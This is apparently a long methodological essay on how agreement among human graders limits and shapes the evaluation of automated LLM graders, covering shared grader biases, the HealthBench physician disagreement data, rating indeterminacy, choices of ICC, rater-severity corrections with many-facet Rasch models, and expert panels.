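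A developer who wants to predict individual graders' grades should score each prediction against the grade that person gave. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in modelling disagreement, does this for ordinal grades by dividing the average distance between the predicted and actual grades by the range of the scale.

### A bias that all graders share

Suppose that all graders overrate long answers by the same amount. Real quality has a variance of 1, the shared bias is unrelated to quality and adds 0.5, and independent error in each grade adds another 0.5. Two graders correlate at 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, so the estimated ceiling on an automated grader's correlation with one grade is √0.75, or 0.87. An automated grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate with one grade at only 1 / √2, or 0.71.

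| Graders per output | Estimated ceiling | Perfect judge of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

An automated grader that copies the preference for length can reach the estimated ceiling in every row. Adding human graders doesn't help, because the bias is part of the true score. PRMSE has the same weakness. It is 0.67 for the perfect judge of quality and 1 for the grader that copies the bias.

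A developer who saw agreement of 0.71, below a ceiling of 0.87, would try to improve the automated grader. Training it on more human grades could raise its agreement to 0.87, but its correlation with real quality would fall from 1 to 0.82.

Finding a bias that graders share takes a different test. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends swapping the order of the responses when graders compare two of them, because a grader who favours whichever comes first will then contradict their own verdict. To test for a preference for length, a developer could pad some answers with harmless repetition and check whether their grades rise.

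Shared errors can also be mistaken for ambiguity. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate a model's own errors from those that the task makes hard to avoid. A second pair of people, who did not help set the reference labels, labels a sample. If people err at rate h and the model at rate m, the method attributes an error rate of h × m / (h + m) to the task, calculated separately for labels that are off by one category and labels that are off by two or more.

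When people and the model each err 20% of the time, the formula attributes 10 percentage points to the task. If a worse model errs 60% of the time, that rises to 15 points, although the task hasn't changed. The formula also uses only the two error rates, so it gives the same answer whether the people and the model err on the same outputs or different ones. If both overrate long answers, the method counts part of that error as task ambiguity. Comparing one-category errors with larger ones is still useful, because larger errors do more damage to later analysis.

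### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's dataset for testing models on medical conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 binary judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a written criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing a response with one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases have exactly two judgments.

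The statistical model explains each judgment by the physician who made it and the criterion being judged. Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance and criteria for 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this residual as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus within-physician noise, and conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural".

The model has no term for the response being graded. Suppose two responses are graded on the same criterion, and both physicians pass one and fail the other. The physicians agree, but the difference between the responses still goes into the residual, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

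The published figures allow a correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time. Half this rate, 0.110, estimates the variance within cases, just as half the gross difference rate estimates the simple response variance in a survey. The pass rate was 77.0%, so the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. So about 62% of the variance lies within cases and 38% between them. If the whole residual had been disagreement, two physicians would have disagreed on about 30% of cases rather than the observed 22%.

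| Source of variance | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's severity | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Differences between cases under one criterion | In the residual | 22% |
| Reactions to particular cases, and within-physician noise | In the residual | 60% |
| Residual | 81.8% | |

With the correction, 38% of the variance is between cases, so the highest possible correlation with one physician's judgment is √0.38, or 0.62. Treating the whole residual as disagreement would put that ceiling at √0.158, or 0.40.

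Some of the remaining disagreement may be predictable. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. This suggests about 8% of the variance comes from stable differences in how physicians read the criteria, which an automated grader could learn if it knew which physician was grading. Severity adds only 2%, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

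Better test conversations might remove some disagreement too. Other physicians had already tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% for prompts with missing information or ambiguous wording, but 13.4% for prompts whose only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Missing context is easier to supply than medical knowledge that nobody has. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and vague prompts may differ from clear ones in other ways.

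Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Simple features such as response length scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.50, and numerical summaries of the text's meaning scored 0.485. These results don't show that the disagreement is random, since it may depend on a medical detail that such summaries don't capture.

### Grading the same output twice

No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the data can't be used to measure how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this inconsistency accounts for 20% to 40% of their residual, based on a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The estimate is very rough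 because borderline biopsies may be harder to judge than typical HealthBench cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that the human grades in existing text-generation benchmarks include no data on whether graders are consistent with themselves. The best evidence therefore comes from related tasks. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, asked 28 people to grade 40 Java assignments by beginners in two batches of 20. One assignment from the first batch reappeared in the second, and 22 graders didn't notice. Only one of those 22 gave it the same grades on all four criteria both times. The two grades for correctness differed by 1.79 on average.

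Agreement between the graders was also poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for the other criteria. The repeated assignment shows that the graders didn't apply even their own standards consistently, so differences between their standards may not account for all of the disagreement. One assignment is too few to estimate how much of it comes from inconsistency.

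With more repeats, a researcher can estimate how much of the disagreement between graders is noise by dividing the mean squared gap between one person's two grades by the mean squared gap between two people's grades. In the example with a total variance of 2, these gaps are 0.8 and 2.0, so noise makes up 40% of the disagreement and the other 60% is stable.

People can be much more consistent than Messer and colleagues' graders. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and their rankings hardly changed. A language model repeated its own scores even more closely, but the paper points out that it may have been repeating the same systematic bias.

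Even when one grader labels the same material twice, the changes can follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then do it again months later. The boundaries stayed in much the same places, but the labels changed. The expert used much the same sequence of labels both times, but shifted by one step. Errors like these affect neighbouring segments together, so they don't average out over segments as quickly as independent errors would. Because the study had only one expert, we can't tell how common this is.

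Automated graders are also noisy. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same summaries, and agreement between each model's runs had alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs improved accuracy against human labels by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Making the models deterministic removed the variation between runs but left accuracy slightly below that of an average run. A developer should average several runs before comparing an automated grader with a ceiling, because the ceiling is for a predictor without noise.

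### When more than one grade is reasonable

A person who gives an answer a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday may not have made a mistake on either day. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because several labels can be correct at once. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a grader considers more than one grade reasonable. They call the requirement to choose a single grade *forced choice*, and it hides this indeterminacy in most grading tasks.

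Suppose half of the graders label a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic". They may be two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may all consider both labels reasonable and pick one at random. The recorded labels look the same in both cases, but "toxic" is acceptable to half of the graders in the first case and to all of them in the second.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which labels graders consider reasonable unless graders have instructions for what to do when several apply. On a scale from 1 to 5, a grader could consider any of 31 sets of grades reasonable but can record only one of five grades.

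An automated grader can match at most half of the labels on the toxic comment, so its agreement ceiling there is 50%. If the graders were picking at random, the ceiling would be the same, even though all of them would accept whichever label the automated grader gave.

Repeated grading would help tell the two situations apart, because people with firm views would repeat their labels, while those picking at random would change them half the time. But it wouldn't distinguish a grader who is sure from one who sees a case for both labels yet always chooses "not toxic".

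Guerdan and colleagues had eight language models do 11 grading tasks in two formats, choosing either one label or all reasonable labels. The models differed in how they chose a single label when more than one was reasonable. When a model had labeled a summary not fluent in the single-label format, the probability that it also selected "fluent" as a reasonable label ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

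Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the missing sets of reasonable labels, using the range of behaviour they had seen in the models. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the human forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse than Mistral Small at reproducing the simulated human decisions about which comments to filter out. This shows that forced choices can lead a developer to choose the wrong automated grader. How often this happens depends on how real people resolve their doubts, which the simulation had to assume.

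The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" category and tell graders exactly when to use it. Graders can instead mark every grade they consider reasonable. This takes more effort per output, but a developer may not need it for every output. In the simulations, collecting both a single grade and the full set of reasonable grades for 100 items worked almost as well as having the full set for every item.

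### Contested and unanimous outputs

Another way to look for irreducible disagreement is to sort outputs by how much their graders agreed. He et al. divide outputs into high-, partial- and low-consensus groups. Each code summary has three grades, so high consensus means all three match, partial means two match, and low means all three differ. An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between these groups. Human agreement on the content of Python code summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 overall but −0.02 in the low-consensus group.

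Chance alone could produce groups of these sizes, so the outputs in that group are not necessarily ones on which people will always disagree. The table compares the actual Python summaries with what we would expect if all the summaries were equally clear and each grader gave a summary its usual grade with probability 2/3 and the grades just above and below with probability 1/6 each. It does the same for Java, with a probability of 80% for the usual grade.

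| | All three agree | Two agree | All differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, actual grades | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Python, equally clear summaries | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| Java, actual grades | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Java, equally clear summaries | 51% | 44% | 5% |

The close match means that the sizes of the groups give no evidence that some summaries are clearer than others, though some may be. A summary with three different grades may have received them by chance. Grades from new graders would show whether people consistently disagree about it.

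In He et al.'s study of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain changes to code, six people graded how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where graders agreed least, GPT-4's agreement with the median grade was 0.63. People's agreement was 0.40 with one another and 0.57 with the median of the other five graders. Because each message had six grades, He et al. could also use three people's grades to identify the contested messages and the other three as the standard. GPT-4's advantage over people then shrank to 0.03, which is too small to mean anything.

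He and colleagues also propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, that gives contested outputs less weight. The contested half of the commit messages receives 17% of the weight. A score of 0 means the automated grader does no better than random grades, and 1 means it is as close to individual people's grades as those grades are to one another. Despite the name, 1 is a human-like level rather than a ceiling, and one automated grader scored 1.13 on code readability.

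A developer can learn more about the automated grader from the unanimous outputs. On code summaries whose content received three identical human grades, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with those grades at only 0.52 to 0.68. Graders can be unanimous by chance, but if the Python summaries were all equally clear, only about 3% of the unanimous grades would differ from the summary's usual grade. Random error in the human grades therefore can't explain most of the shortfall. The models must be missing something that the graders share, which could be a better understanding of the code or a common bias.

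## When there are only a few graders

A grading study may have only three graders who each score hundreds of outputs, so each grader's severity affects a large share of the data. In this respect, graders are more like survey interviewers, whose manner can affect everyone they interview, than like survey respondents, who may number in the thousands and each answer only about themselves.

### The survey formula for shared interviewers

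Survey researchers express the resulting loss of precision as the *interviewer design effect*. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* gives the formula

1 + ρ × (m − 1),

where m is the average number of interviews per interviewer and ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. This is how many interviews would estimate the average equally well if a different interviewer had conducted each one.

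*Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives a usual range for ρ of 1% to 12%, with most values below 2%, though ρ can be higher for sensitive questions. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study in Zambia, 16 interviewers conducted at least 60 interviews each and accounted for about a sixth of the variance. With exactly 60 interviews each, the design effect is 10.8, and the 960 interviews have an effective sample size of 89. More interviews by the same 16 people could not raise the effective sample size above 96, which is 16 divided by ρ.

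For grades, ρ is the share of variance due to severity. It was 0.10 in the earlier example, where severity contributed 0.2 to a total variance of 2. The table assumes each output gets one grade and graders have equal workloads.

| Outputs | Graders | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 25.9 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 50.9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 13.4 | 75 |

Doubling the number of graders nearly doubles the effective sample size, while doubling the number of outputs barely increases it. Even if grader severity accounted for only 2% of the variance, as it did among the HealthBench physicians, 1,000 outputs split among four graders would have an effective sample size of 167.

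Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, warn survey planners against the same mistake. Planners who see a large design effect in earlier data may recruit more respondents, when hiring more interviewers or training them better would help more. The University of Michigan appendix adds that hiring can backfire if it uses up the money for training and supervision.

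The formula describes the precision of an average grade. If the same people grade two chatbots, the graders' severity cancels out of the comparison. An agreement ceiling depends on variances instead of averages, and its precision depends separately on the number of outputs and the number of graders.

### Too few outputs

Suppose two people grade the same 50 outputs, and the ICC for a single grade, ignoring differences in how severely they grade, is 0.50. The estimated ceiling on an automated grader's correlation with their average grade is then 0.82, but this estimate is based on only 50 outputs.

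*Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities needed for a confidence interval for the ICC. With two graders, the *mean square between outputs* is twice the variance of the outputs' average grades. The *mean square error* is the variance left in single grades after subtracting the effects of the output and the grader. If true scores and errors both have a variance of 1, the mean square between outputs is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and the mean square error is 1, so their ratio, F, is 3.

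The reliability of the two graders' average is 1 − 1/F, and the ceiling is therefore √(1 − 1/F). With 50 outputs and two graders, the estimated F falls within a factor of 1.762 of the real one in 95% of studies. This factor comes from the F distribution with 49 and 49 degrees of freedom. The limits are

F = 3 / 1.762 = 1.70, which gives a ceiling of √(1 − 1/1.70) = 0.64

F = 3 × 1.762 = 5.29, which gives a ceiling of √(1 − 1/5.29) = 0.90.

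An automated grader with a correlation of 0.62 might therefore be almost perfect, or it might miss more than half of the variance in true scores. More outputs narrow the interval:

| Outputs graded by both people | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

The calculation assumes that true scores and errors follow normal distributions, which grades from 1 to 5 can only approximate. If most outputs are good and a few are terrible, the variance depends heavily on how many terrible ones the sample happens to include, so the interval is too narrow.

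Researchers can avoid the normality assumption by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data many times and recalculating the ICC each time, but they have to choose carefully what to resample. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, 16 people scored ten therapy sessions on nine criteria, and the researchers resampled the 90 combinations of session and criterion. Scores for the same session probably resemble one another, so treating the 90 combinations as independent is likely to make the confidence interval too narrow. Every new sample also included the same 16 raters, so the interval doesn't account for how differently other raters might have scored.

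### Too few graders

Having the same few graders grade more outputs does little to show how much severity varies in the population of graders. With two graders, the estimate depends on a single difference between their averages. Graders A and B in the ten-output example both average 3.5, so the estimated variance of severity is zero. This could be because all graders are equally strict, or because A and B happen to be similarly strict in a population that varies widely.

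If severity is normally distributed and each grader scores enough outputs to make random error in the averages negligible, the interval comes from the chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of graders minus one. With two graders, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 1,000 times the estimate (1 / 0.00098). With three, it is about 40 times the estimate (2 / 0.0506).

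The last column of the table shows the effect on the ceiling for matching one grade from a randomly chosen grader. It uses the earlier example, with variances of 1 for true scores, 0.2 for severity and 0.8 for other error, and treats only the severity figure as uncertain. The estimated ceiling is 0.71 in every row.

| Graders | Upper limit for the variance of severity | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
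| 2 | 1,000 times the estimate | 0.07 to 0.74 |
| 3 | 40 times | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| 5 | 8 times | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| 10 | 3.3 times | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.1 times | 0.67 to 0.72 |

With two graders, the upper limit for the variance is about 200, but grades from 1 to 5 can't have a variance above 4, so the two graders' averages barely limit how large the variance could be. A developer could borrow a severity estimate from a larger study, such as the one with 186 physicians, but graders with different training or instructions may vary more than those physicians did.

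*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the advice to use at least 30 observations and three raters for an ICC. With that minimum and an ICC of 0.50, the ceiling on agreement with the three raters' average could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93, even ignoring differences in how severely the raters grade. The true variance of those differences could be 40 times its estimate.

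### How the choice of ICC changes the ceiling

The same grades can give different ceilings, depending on the form of the ICC. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) explains the choices. In a *one-way* design, each output has its own set of graders, so differences in grader severity can't be separated from other error. In a complete *two-way* design, the same people grade every output, so researchers can either count those differences as error (absolute agreement) or leave them out (consistency).

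An analysis can also treat graders as *random*, a sample from a larger population, or as *fixed*, the only people of interest. The table shows the example under three designs, with the 0.8 of other error split into 0.4 for graders' stable reactions to particular outputs and 0.4 for within-grader noise.

| Who grades, and whose opinion counts | Reliability of an average of two grades | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
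| A new random pair for each output | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same pair throughout, representing graders in general | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| The same pair throughout, where only their own opinion counts | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The ceiling is highest when only the pair's own opinion counts, because their stable reactions are then part of the true score. That score has a variance of 1 + 0.4/2 = 1.2, and noise in the pair's average adds another 0.2. To reach the resulting ceiling of 0.93, an automated grader would have to learn what these two people like and dislike. The standard formulas for fixed raters define the true-score part differently, so a published ICC labelled "fixed" may not mean this.

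ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed when measuring reliability between raters. That suits a developer who wants an automated grader to stand in for a wider pool of people. If a company really does want to reproduce the judgement of its two senior reviewers, the higher ceiling is the relevant one, but estimating it requires each reviewer to grade some outputs twice.

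An absolute-agreement ICC gives a reliability of 0.67 even when the same pair grades everything. The square root of 0.67 is then too low a ceiling for a correlation, because the pair's severity doesn't affect the correlation. The absolute-agreement ICC is useful when grades have to be comparable between different sets of graders.

Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguished six forms of the ICC, and McGraw and Wong later listed ten. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* matches the two sets of names. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, ICC(1,1) is one-way, ICC(2,1) is absolute agreement with random raters, and ICC(3,1) is consistency with fixed raters. A paper that reports only "the ICC" leaves its ceiling ambiguous. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers can shop among coefficients for the most flattering result. In many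 grading projects, graders overlap on only some outputs, so the design is neither one-way nor complete, and ten Hove and colleagues consider it wrong to analyse such data as if they came from either design.

### Putting graders and outputs on one scale

When graders have scored different outputs, a low average could come from a strict grader or from poor outputs. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates severity and quality together. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes it as an extension of the Rasch model from educational testing, with raters, criteria and tasks as possible additional "facets". Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs in this form:

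log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a grader gives grade k, and difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the criterion. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a grader gives the higher of two neighbouring grades rather than the lower, measured in *logits*. The thresholds differ slightly from those in the vaccine example because each one marks the point where two neighbouring grades are equally likely.

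Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so a 5 is 2.7 times as likely as a 4. For a strict grader with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two grades are equally likely. The model can also include separate thresholds for each grader, which capture habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

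Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* says the model assumes, among other things, that effects are additive and that raters act independently. A grader who is strict only about medical answers violates the additivity assumption. The basic model also treats severity as constant over time, although newer versions, such as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), let it change.

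The model can't separate severity from quality unless the graders score some of the same outputs. If one grader scores outputs 1 to 50 and another scores 51 to 100, adding one logit to the second grader's severity and to the quality of outputs 51 to 100 leaves every probability unchanged. The model therefore fits the grades equally well whether the second grader is strict or not. Shared outputs remove this ambiguity, because their quality is the same for both graders.

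Graders don't all have to score the same outputs, as long as shared outputs link them. In *Efficacy for writing self-regulation, attitude toward writing*, 24 people rated an average of 488.5 school texts each, and 50 shared texts linked them all. With the error variance of 0.8 from the example, the estimated difference in severity between two graders would have a standard error of 0.18 points with 50 shared outputs and 0.40 points with ten.

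Randomly assigning outputs to graders is another way to compare their severity. If each of two graders scores 500 randomly chosen outputs, the two sets have nearly the same average quality, so a large difference in average grades suggests that one grader is more severe. But if no output has two grades, the developer can't estimate reliability.

Patz (2002) presents a *hierarchical rater model* to correct a different problem in how the many-facet model accumulates information from several ratings of the same work. A hundred graders could establish the quality of one chatbot answer very precisely, but they would have seen only one of the chatbot's answers. A hierarchical model separates the quality of the answer from the ability of the chatbot that wrote it.

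### Does correction change the results?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed OpenAI's data on news summaries. Fifteen trained people had rated 639 summaries on 7-point scales for coherence, factual accuracy, content coverage and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings in total. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

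At least two people rated each of 371 summaries. QWK between raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the criterion. For factual accuracy, raters agreed exactly 68.5% of the time, but QWK was 0.50 because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the language models. Correcting for each rater's severity and use of the scale moved two models trained on human feedback ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The people who rated one of those two models scored it severely, and one of them strongly favoured the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages had misrepresented the models' relative quality.

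The new ranking may not be the right one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a combined version that included the source. Quality estimates from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a reference point, and the paper doesn't describe one. A simpler model with no rater effects also produced part of the reordering, moving one of the human-feedback models from third to second place among the language models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

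Estimating separate thresholds for every rater also requires a lot of data, since a 7-point scale has six thresholds per rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that many of their estimates of how raters used the scale came from small samples. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a study with Patz and Wilson that compared models for combined human and machine scoring. When few responses had overlapping scores, a simpler model with fixed thresholds often did better than more complex many-facet models. More overlap made estimates of test-takers' ability more stable.

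Xiao, Patz and Wilson also found that systematic bias caused more estimation error than random inconsistency in the machine's scores. Combining human and machine scores helped most when their biases ran in opposite directions. If a person scores 0.4 points too high and a machine 0.4 too low, the errors cancel in the average, but averaging doesn't reduce the error if both score 0.4 too high. A developer who doesn't know the direction of each bias in advance can't rely on this benefit. In a mathematics assessment, the researchers stabilised the scale by anchoring the open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones, but many AI outputs have no comparable answer key.

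With enough human raters, a scale estimated from their ratings can serve as the anchor. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hate speech. They had nine language models rate 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity.

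In this study, raters with lower severity are more likely to label a comment as hateful. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, with estimates from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the models were nine independent draws from the human population, the chance of all nine falling below the median would be 1 in 512. A developer who adds several automated graders to a small human panel therefore shouldn't count each one as another independent person.

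High agreement hid other differences that a single severity correction would miss. Averaged over the models, QWK with the median human answer was between 0.70 and 0.92 on every question. Yet in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity differed significantly from its overall severity. One comment told an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of the people who rated it called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the language models. Reversing the order of the questions also made four models significantly stricter.

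### What two or three graders can establish

Even with only two graders, a developer can estimate how much stricter one is than the other if both grade enough of the same outputs. With 100 shared outputs, the standard error of the difference in strictness would be 0.13 points in the example. The developer can then more fairly compare outputs graded by different panel members.

But a few graders give only a rough estimate of how much severity varies across the population, even when each grader's severity is estimated precisely. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* reports severities for five raters of a management test, from −1.01 to −0.33 logits, each with a standard error of 0.04. The five severities have a standard deviation of 0.25, but if the population is normal, its standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.72.

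The model also cannot show whether the whole panel is strict. Adding the same amount to every grader's severity and every output's quality leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually set the average severity to zero. Three equally strict graders would then appear to have normal severity, and the outputs would appear worse than they are. To show that the panel is strict, analysts need grades from other people or an anchor like the human scale for hate speech.

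Correcting for severity also leaves the error from graders' stable reactions to particular outputs and from noise. In the example, removing severity completely raises the reliability of a single grade from 0.50 to 0.56 and the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.75.

With only two graders, their correlation also doesn't show which is more reliable. A correlation of 0.50 could mean that both have a reliability of 0.50, in which case a perfect automated grader would correlate at 0.71 with each. It could also mean that one has a reliability of 0.90 and the other 0.28, in which case a perfect automated grader would correlate at 0.95 with the more reliable one and 0.53 with the other.

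A third grader makes it possible to estimate each grader's reliability separately, with the same formula used for three rounds of a survey. If X correlates at 0.6 with both Y and Z, and Y and Z correlate at 0.4, the reliability of X is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 0.90. Y and Z each have a reliability of 0.40. This method requires that the graders' errors be independent and that all three grade many of the same outputs. A grader with a low estimate may also have a principled reason for disagreeing with the others.

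Spreading the same number of grades over more people can help. Suppose a developer collects 600 grades, two for each of 300 outputs. If the same two people do all the grading, the average grade has a standard error of 0.32 points. If 20 people grade 30 outputs each, in changing pairs so that everyone shares outputs with several others, the standard error falls to 0.12. The upper limit for the variance of grader severity also falls, from about 1,000 times the estimate to about twice it.

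## When the graders are experts

Grading medical advice or laboratory protocols requires expertise, and a developer can often afford only a few experts. The ceiling formula works for these graders only if each output has one true score and the graders' errors are independent. Expertise can make those assumptions either more or less plausible.

### What expertise adds

Suppose half the laboratory protocols in a set contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. Lay graders who can't see the mistake give both halves similar grades. Experts mark the faulty half down, which increases the variance of true scores. They should also guess less, which reduces error variance. Both effects raise reliability.

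Experts agree well when they have something definite to check. In *RouterWorld* (2026), six experts judged 150 answers, largely to questions with unambiguous answers, and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.835. The same pair of experts can agree much less when they grade less definite qualities. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts graded emotional-support replies on three qualities, with a kappa of 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse".

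But professions have schools of thought. Suppose grades from experts in the same school correlate at 0.7 and grades from experts in different schools at 0.2. A developer who hires two experts from one school would estimate the ceiling against a single grade at √0.7, or 0.84. With experts from two different schools, the estimate would be √0.2, or 0.45. Experts who trained together may also share mistaken conventions, which raise the estimated ceiling as any shared bias does.

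### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied how much experts agree about AI responses to people in distress. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicide or reinforcing delusions. The messages varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered all 90 messages, giving 360 responses.

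Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. Each then graded all 360 responses alone, scoring eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows their average grades and two measures of agreement. The ICC is the absolute-agreement version for a single grade.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
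|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
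| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common rule of thumb. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages was 1.69 points, on boundaries.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three grades for a response lay from their mean. This distance averaged 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. For scale, grades of 4, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.44. The paper describes disagreement as highest on suicide and self-harm, although its table shows a slightly higher average, 0.602, for responses about hallucinations.

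The difference between the suicide and ADHD categories was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but this test compares a category near the top of the ranking with the one at the bottom, and such pairs often look different by chance. Each category also contains only nine user messages, with four responses to each. The finding is plausible but needs a larger test.

In interviews after the grading, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, which a safe but cold response might prevent. C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that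 the disagreement reflects these clinical frameworks rather than measurement error.

### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The chance figure is the disagreement between grades paired at random from the pool of all graders' grades. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if graders disagree more than the random pairs do.

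A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative, even when neither grader prefers the responses that the other dislikes. Suppose one grader gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, so they disagree every time. Half of the pooled grades are 4s and half are 2s, so random pairs disagree only half the time, and alpha is 1 − 1/0.5, or −1.

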